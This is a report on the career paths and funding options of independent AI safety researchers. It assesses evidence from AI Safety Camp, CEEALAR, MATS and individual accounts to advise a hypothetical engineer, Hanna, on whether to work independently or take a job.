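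Holton and Yagudin's team relied mainly on the records of 101 people who attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. All three were virtual, so the result is relevant to people who can't move to London or Berkeley. Of the 101, 21 had no publications before the camp and at least one on AI or AI safety afterwards, not counting the camp project itself or work that followed from it. The team then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight, or 7.9% of the 101.

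Arb Research also surveyed participants from every camp, but only 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, although the assessment later gives the number as five. Another eight said it had given them a push in a direction they were already going. If none of the people who didn't reply changed course because of the camp, the rate would be four out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research thought 7.9% was a more reasonable estimate than any figure from the survey, and gave a 70% chance that the true rate was between 5% and 10%.

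This is better evidence than CEEALAR's, because the team looked at what people did instead of asking them what they would have done otherwise. But the team had no comparison group. The camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight might have published without it. If half would have, the rate falls to 4% and the cost of each new researcher doubles. Removing people with research experience doesn't solve this, because a beginner may be determined to enter the field anyway, and an experienced programmer may need encouragement.

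The cost per new researcher depends even more on the camp's budget. The organisers proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and the assessment assumed 100 participants.

| Annual budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

Holton and Yagudin used the two middle figures for their headline estimate of $12,000 to $30,000. AI Safety Camp quoted this range as a preliminary result in a funding appeal, but left out the two extremes, which differ by a factor of ten. The three camps in the study had about 34 participants each. The same share might not become researchers in a programme three times as large, since mentors could have more people to look after and less time for each.

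The assessment estimated that a one-year grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to learn AI safety costs about $53,000. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but it takes people at an earlier stage and lasts only a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that somebody else has to pay for the participants' next year. They also thought that producing more researchers won't help if a lack of money is holding the field back.

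The assessment doesn't show whether the new researchers are good, because Holton and Yagudin chose not to judge quality. They thought it too difficult to say how much a piece of AI safety research is worth. A person needed only one publication to be counted among the 21, and that publication could be about AI in general, perhaps even about making AI more powerful.

The judges weren't entirely disinterested either. In a note added to the assessment, Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were former participants with friends in the camp's community. Holton investigated independently, but both directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Leech also appears in the text as a typical researcher produced by the camp. The result is somewhat more credible, however, because Holton changed his mind. He had expected almost everyone to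 be heading for AI safety anyway, and was surprised by how many people seemed to owe their position to the camp.

For Hanna, the assessment is mildly encouraging about working remotely with a mentor and a team. It isn't evidence that an institute offering only an affiliation would help her, because the camp gave participants a project, colleagues and a deadline.

No known outside evaluation from 2025 or 2026 compares the research of independent researchers with and without support. ARENA, a training programme that uses LISA's London office, reported that participants in its sixth edition gave an average of 8.7 out of 10 when asked whether it had left them much better placed to contribute to technical AI safety. They answered at the end of the programme, before they had had time to contribute much.

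### Publication counts

Nobody seems to have published a count of papers or citations for RIIS 2.0, IGDORE or the Seeds of Science Research Collective, let alone one limited to existential risk. Someone could make a rough count for RIIS 2.0 from its identifier in the Research Organization Registry.

A count of papers would show how active the institute's Fellows are, but very little about what the institute does for them. If Hanna paid her $100 and added the institute's name to a paper she had already finished, the count would go up by one even though the institute had contributed nothing to it. A professor who listed the institute as a second affiliation would add papers that a university had paid for. Citation counts have the same problem, and a few well-known Fellows could account for most of the citations.

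A more useful study would compare each Fellow's output for two years before and after joining with that of people who joined two years later. Both groups wanted to join, so they are probably similarly motivated. If early members published more while later members had not yet joined, the institute might be part of the reason. But a low fee and an email address probably have a small effect, and detecting it would take far more Fellows than a new institute is likely to have.

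Research organisations that employ people do publish lists of publications, but these are also hard to compare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* lists publications from the first half of the year on "model personas", the characters a language model can adopt. Some report experimental results, one collects ideas for future research, and a staff member wrote another with outside collaborators. The institute's salaried affiliates presumably contributed little to the list, because their programme launched only in June. A similar list in a year could show what they have produced, particularly if it separates their work from that of other staff.

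### Notable work by independent researchers

Independent researchers have done work that others in AI safety use. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist described the "logit lens", a simple way to see which word a language model rates most likely at each stage of its calculation. It became a standard tool for studying how these models work. Wentworth developed the idea of natural abstractions, which holds that very different minds would tend to form the same high-level concepts. If he is right, it may be easier to find human concepts inside an AI system. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) explains in detail how a small neural network learned a type of addition. Neel Nanda, one of its five authors, gave his affiliation as independent.

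These examples show that people can do good AI safety research without an employer. They don't establish a success rate, because nobody knows how many people tried. Three successes among 30 researchers would be a rate of 10%, and among 3,000 it would be 0.1%. People remember the logit lens because it worked, while someone who spent the same year on a useless method probably never published it. Sempere avoided counting only successes by starting with a list of everyone who had received a grant, though he couldn't find out what several of them had done.

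The researchers who succeeded may also differ from a typical applicant. Nanda had worked at Anthropic before he became independent, and two of his co-authors were at the University of California, Berkeley. Wentworth had a technical background in several fields. Hanna has more experience as an engineer than as a researcher, so Nanda's and Wentworth's records are a poor guide to her chances.

The examples also do not support the case for an institute. Wentworth had grants, and none of the three projects is known to have depended on a virtual institute. An institute might have helped the work come out sooner or helped more people do something similar, but this is as hard to establish from a list of successes as the success rate is.

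## Effects on careers

Even if Hanna's paper adds little to AI safety, the year she spent on it might lead to a job where she contributes much more. It might also leave her with no savings, no referee and a gap in her CV. Both outcomes depend partly on the kind of support she had.

### Time, published work and contacts

Few people can change field in their spare time. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, policy, law and other professions called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Unlike an affiliation, a grant or a room at CEEALAR gives people time to make such a change.

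Two months can be enough for someone to learn whether the work suits them. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two months on a Long-Term Future Fund grant, in which the researcher spent a week or two on an open problem in each of several branches of alignment. The researcher found it easier than expected to start contributing, and wanted to continue. Running experiments took less time than expected, but choosing the next step and writing up the results took much longer. Hanna might find the same, since she is a better programmer than researcher.

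Independent researchers can also show employers their written work. Hobbhahn points out that they have to create their own credentials because they don't receive a certificate, as they would for a degree. *I'm glad I joined an experienced 20 person organization* describes a choice between independent research on AI governance and a job on the events team of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its author took the job and says that earlier independent projects were very helpful in getting it. But the author expects employers outside effective altruism would understand a job there more easily than a series of grant-funded experiments.

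Where researchers publish may matter for the same reason. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the AI safety community. LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication among alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey. Such a post may impress a safety organisation whose staff read the site, but a university hiring committee may ignore it. Hanna could reach both by posting her paper on LessWrong and submitting it to a conference.

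An institute's name on an independent researcher's blog post would probably make little difference to her career, but a manager who helped her finish the post could. In spring and summer 2024, MATS ran a four-month extension in which 36 fellows continued their projects with less contact with their mentors. Each fellow had a research manager, who helped with planning, papers and morale. About 75% published their work in some form, and many said the extension was often the only period in which they produced anything an outsider could assess.

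Researchers usually make contacts through a programme, while those working from home on a grant have to find collaborators themselves. In the 2024 survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS. A former participant in AI Safety Camp wrote that a project they began there was still going two years later at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The participant, who later gave the camp €5,000, thought there was a good chance they would never have entered the field without it.

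### Income, illness and visas

After the first month of the two-month trial, the researcher applied to Lightspeed Grants, which rejected the application. With no income until another grant arrived, they signed up to deliver food to pay the rent. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey, who had applied for AI safety jobs for years, called short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it".

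A software developer in Kagoshima, Japan, gives a fuller account in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, funded the developer for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The developer settled on $5,000 a month, which also had to cover social insurance, time spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without a grant. Nine months at that rate is $45,000, or $3,750 a month over a full year. Two funds then rejected the developer's applications. After four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, the developer took a software job.

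Longer grants would give researchers more time to produce results before they have to apply for new funding, which larger grants of the same length don't do. Suppose funders take three months to answer, and Hanna wants time to apply twice before her money runs out. She then has to send her first application six months before her grant ends. With a one-year grant, she would have half a year of results to show by then, but with a six-month grant she would have to apply on her first day.

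Employment status matters most when something goes wrong. If Hanna is ill for two months during her first grant, she still spends about $10,000 of it on living costs, and nobody extends it. A contractor is in much the same position, although some countries let self-employed people join the public sickness scheme. As an employee of CLR or of a fiscal sponsor such as Ashgro, she would normally get the sick pay and pension contributions that local law requires. An employer contribution of 6% on a $60,000 salary would add $3,600 a year to her pension. But a sponsor's contract ends with the grant, so it wouldn't make her next year any more certain.

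The events organiser at the Centre for Effective Altruism had private healthcare through the job, which helped with the effects of a concussion. When a project made them very anxious, their manager went through the remaining work with them, and the organiser felt much better by the end of the week. Hanna could buy private healthcare herself, but she would find it harder to replace a manager's support.

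Visas can limit a career even when funding is available. According to MATS, foreign fellows could get permission for up to six months of independent research in London, while the United States typically limited visits to three months at a time, which was shorter than the extension. Almost half of the extension fellows worked remotely, mainly for visa or personal reasons. Researchers with visa problems need an employer that can sponsor them, such as CLR, because affiliation with a virtual institute doesn't give them the right to live in a country.

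### References and closed networks

The developer in Kagoshima thought the rejections came partly from not having relationships with people who could have convinced the fund managers. Kagoshima is far from the main research centres, and for family reasons, the developer didn't want to move. AI Safety Camp chose the developer's proposal for one of its teams in 2020, but no funder would pay for the months of the camp.

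In the comments, the developer wished they had had a mentor in 2016 with time for a weekly video call. The mentor should have noticed that the developer lacked a foundation in machine learning and recommended a year or two of study before any research. The mentor could also have written a reference later. RIIS 2.0 could confirm that Hanna was a member, and CEEALAR's staff could describe how she works and takes criticism. An AI safety employer would probably learn more from a manager or co-author who knows her subject.

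Outsiders also struggle to find out what others are working on. The events organiser got access to more private write-ups after joining the Centre for Effective Altruism, because people had better reason to trust the organiser's competence and intentions. An independent researcher may spend weeks narrowing a question and consulting friendly experts, then learn that an organisation has nearly finished the same study, which the experts hadn't heard about either. An institute with contacts at other organisations could ask on its members' behalf whether anyone is already working on a topic, without asking to see the results. None of the virtual institutes is known to do this.

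A desk near other people is a cheaper remedy for isolation. The researcher on the two-month trial worked from home in the first month and in a local effective altruism office in the second, and said the office made a lot of difference. Colleagues there made them take breaks, listened when they were stuck and gave quick feedback. The second month may have been easier for other reasons, but Hanna could rent a desk for a month to test whether it helps.

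*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a 2026 post, cites a survey of people working on AI safety in which 32% reported loneliness or isolation and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The post doesn't separate independent researchers from employees, so these figures can't show that working alone caused the loneliness. Bene, who commented on the post, found broadly similar problems in surveys of early-career academics, though those surveys asked different questions. Bene suggests that insecure jobs and repeated selection may explain much of the strain in both groups. This is plausible, but Bene could find no census of how many people in AI safety have stable jobs.

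### What former residents and fellows do now

When CEEALAR was about five years old, a prospective donor asked on Manifund how often its residents succeeded. The operations manager estimated that, of about 200 past guests whom staff knew something about, at least half still worked in the cause areas of effective altruism and roughly 10 held high-impact roles. He also estimated that at least a third of those still in these areas, or about 33 people, could not have started or continued such work without CEEALAR. He said CEEALAR lacked concrete data because it had only recently got back in touch with its alumni after the pandemic and changes of staff.

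The manager gave few details about the high-impact roles. He knew of former guests working on machine learning and AI safety, including an engineer at DeepMind, an assistant at Anthropic and a contractor for OpenAI. Such jobs show that employers valued these people, but some could involve making AI more powerful rather than safer. Ten people is 5% of the 200, and the estimate leaves out guests the staff knew nothing about.

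MATS has better records. The most useful for comparison are its 2024 alumni survey and a follow-up of the extension fellows about five months after they finished. Its most recent alumni survey, from 2025, is less useful because it has no published response rate and doesn't count independent researchers.

| Group | Basis | Still in the field | Independent | In a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEEALAR's past guests | Staff estimates for about 200 people | At least half, in any area effective altruists favour | Not given | About 10 in "high-impact roles" |
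| MATS alumni, 2024 | 72 replies, 46% of those eligible | 78%, in alignment or control | 29% | 49% working or interning on alignment or control |
| MATS extension fellows, December 2024 | 18 replies from 36 fellows | 83%, at least partly, in AI safety | 33% | 6% or about 17% at safety organisations |

The 49% includes interns and may include doctoral students, so it isn't quite the share who were hired. MATS reports that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview, and that 64% of those who gave details accepted an offer. If those who gave details were typical of the people who got past the first interview, about 25 of the 72 respondents, or 35%, had accepted a job.

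The extension figures come from so few people that one person changes them by almost six percentage points. MATS reported in its summary that 6% were at technical safety organisations, but in the main text that about 17% were at established organisations, so the two may use different definitions. Another 22% were doing PhDs, and 17%, or three people, had no job. MATS called this a partial failure of how it prepared fellows to leave, and also blamed the shortage of jobs.

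The table does not show that MATS does more for careers than CEEALAR, because MATS is more selective. It accepted about 15% of applicants in 2024, according to Kidd, its chief executive, while CEEALAR asks for no qualifications. Many MATS fellows would have done well elsewhere. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done instead, 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% a job at a technology company outside alignment.

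Suppose a selective programme admits 100 people, of whom 70 would have worked in AI safety anyway and 78 end up doing so. A house that admits almost anyone also takes 100 people, of whom 20 would have entered the field anyway and 50 do. The programme has the higher success rate, but the house changed more careers, 30 compared with 8. Neither MATS nor CEEALAR has measured how many careers it has changed, though Kidd has discussed choosing MATS fellows at random from the applicants.

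Alumni who don't reply also make the figures uncertain. If none of the MATS alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment or control in 2024, the share who did would fall from 78% of respondents to 36% of all alumni, and if all of them did, it would rise to 90%. MATS says the people who answered its 2025 survey were disproportionately engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper bound on its effect. According to that survey's commentary, alumni credited connections and credentials more often than skills, but the most common single answer, given by 32 people, was better research or technical skills.

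In its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS says about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. Bene suspects that many who stay in the field are moving between temporary positions, and cites, among other evidence, a study of 647 people from nine fellowships, 11.1% of whom did another fellowship afterwards. Repeat fellowships at that rate can't account for most of the 80%, though grants and PhDs are temporary too.

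### Whether independence should be a short stage

Hobbhahn thinks independent research is probably temporary for most people, for instance half a year of building skills before applying to an organisation. The events organiser similarly argues that most of the value of independent projects comes after a person stops being independent. The organiser was only about 60% sure that taking their job was right, and the job wasn't in research, so this is weak support.

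The surveys can't settle the matter because they record each person at only one moment, so they don't show how long anyone stayed independent. MATS would need to survey the same people again later.

People who finish a short stage also need a job to go to. Most of the extension fellows hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to and did. According to Bene, MATS interviewed employers and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations were mainly hiring senior people who need little supervision, and that AI companies filled most posts internally. If that is still true, six months alone won't make a beginner employable, and their funding may run out before they are skilled enough.

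Some people create their own jobs by founding organisations. Hobbhahn later co-founded Apollo Research, and one of the extension fellows co-founded Decode Research, another safety organisation. A MATS alumnus wrote in the 2024 survey that Apollo wouldn't exist without the programme. It is hard to credit these organisations to independent work alone, because their founders also had mentors and peers.

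For people without research training, a paid job may be a better first step. The developer in Kagoshima regretted trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning, partly because each application took up to a week. They also regretted moving between topics, which meant starting from scratch each time. One commenter advised others to spend a year or two as a machine-learning engineer anywhere before joining a safety team. The developer agreed, but the advice came four years too late for them. Kidd, who runs MATS, thinks independent research is a worse option even for many of the skilled researchers and engineers the programme rejects.

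The claim seems wrong for people like Wentworth, who have a distinctive agenda and reliable funding. In 2021 he expected to earn about $90,000 from research he chose himself. He also warned readers of *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that independence brings all the demands of self-employment. Such people have less to gain from a job unless it offers the same freedom.

It may also fail for people who can't move and have no suitable employer nearby, and for those who support their research with other work. Another commenter on *I'm leaving AI alignment* gave up hope of contributing in about 2005, became a software engineer in 2011 and returned to alignment in 2017 as a serious hobby that didn't depend on grants. The developer in Kagoshima didn't leave entirely either, and within a year was coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp.

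Hanna can return to engineering if research doesn't work out, so a year of independence is a smaller risk for her than for someone without another profession. It would make sense for her to apply for both jobs and grants halfway through the year. If the only suitable jobs are in London or Berkeley and she wants to stay in Kraków, she may be better off planning for several years of independence, with an employment contract through a sponsor, than treating each grant as her last.
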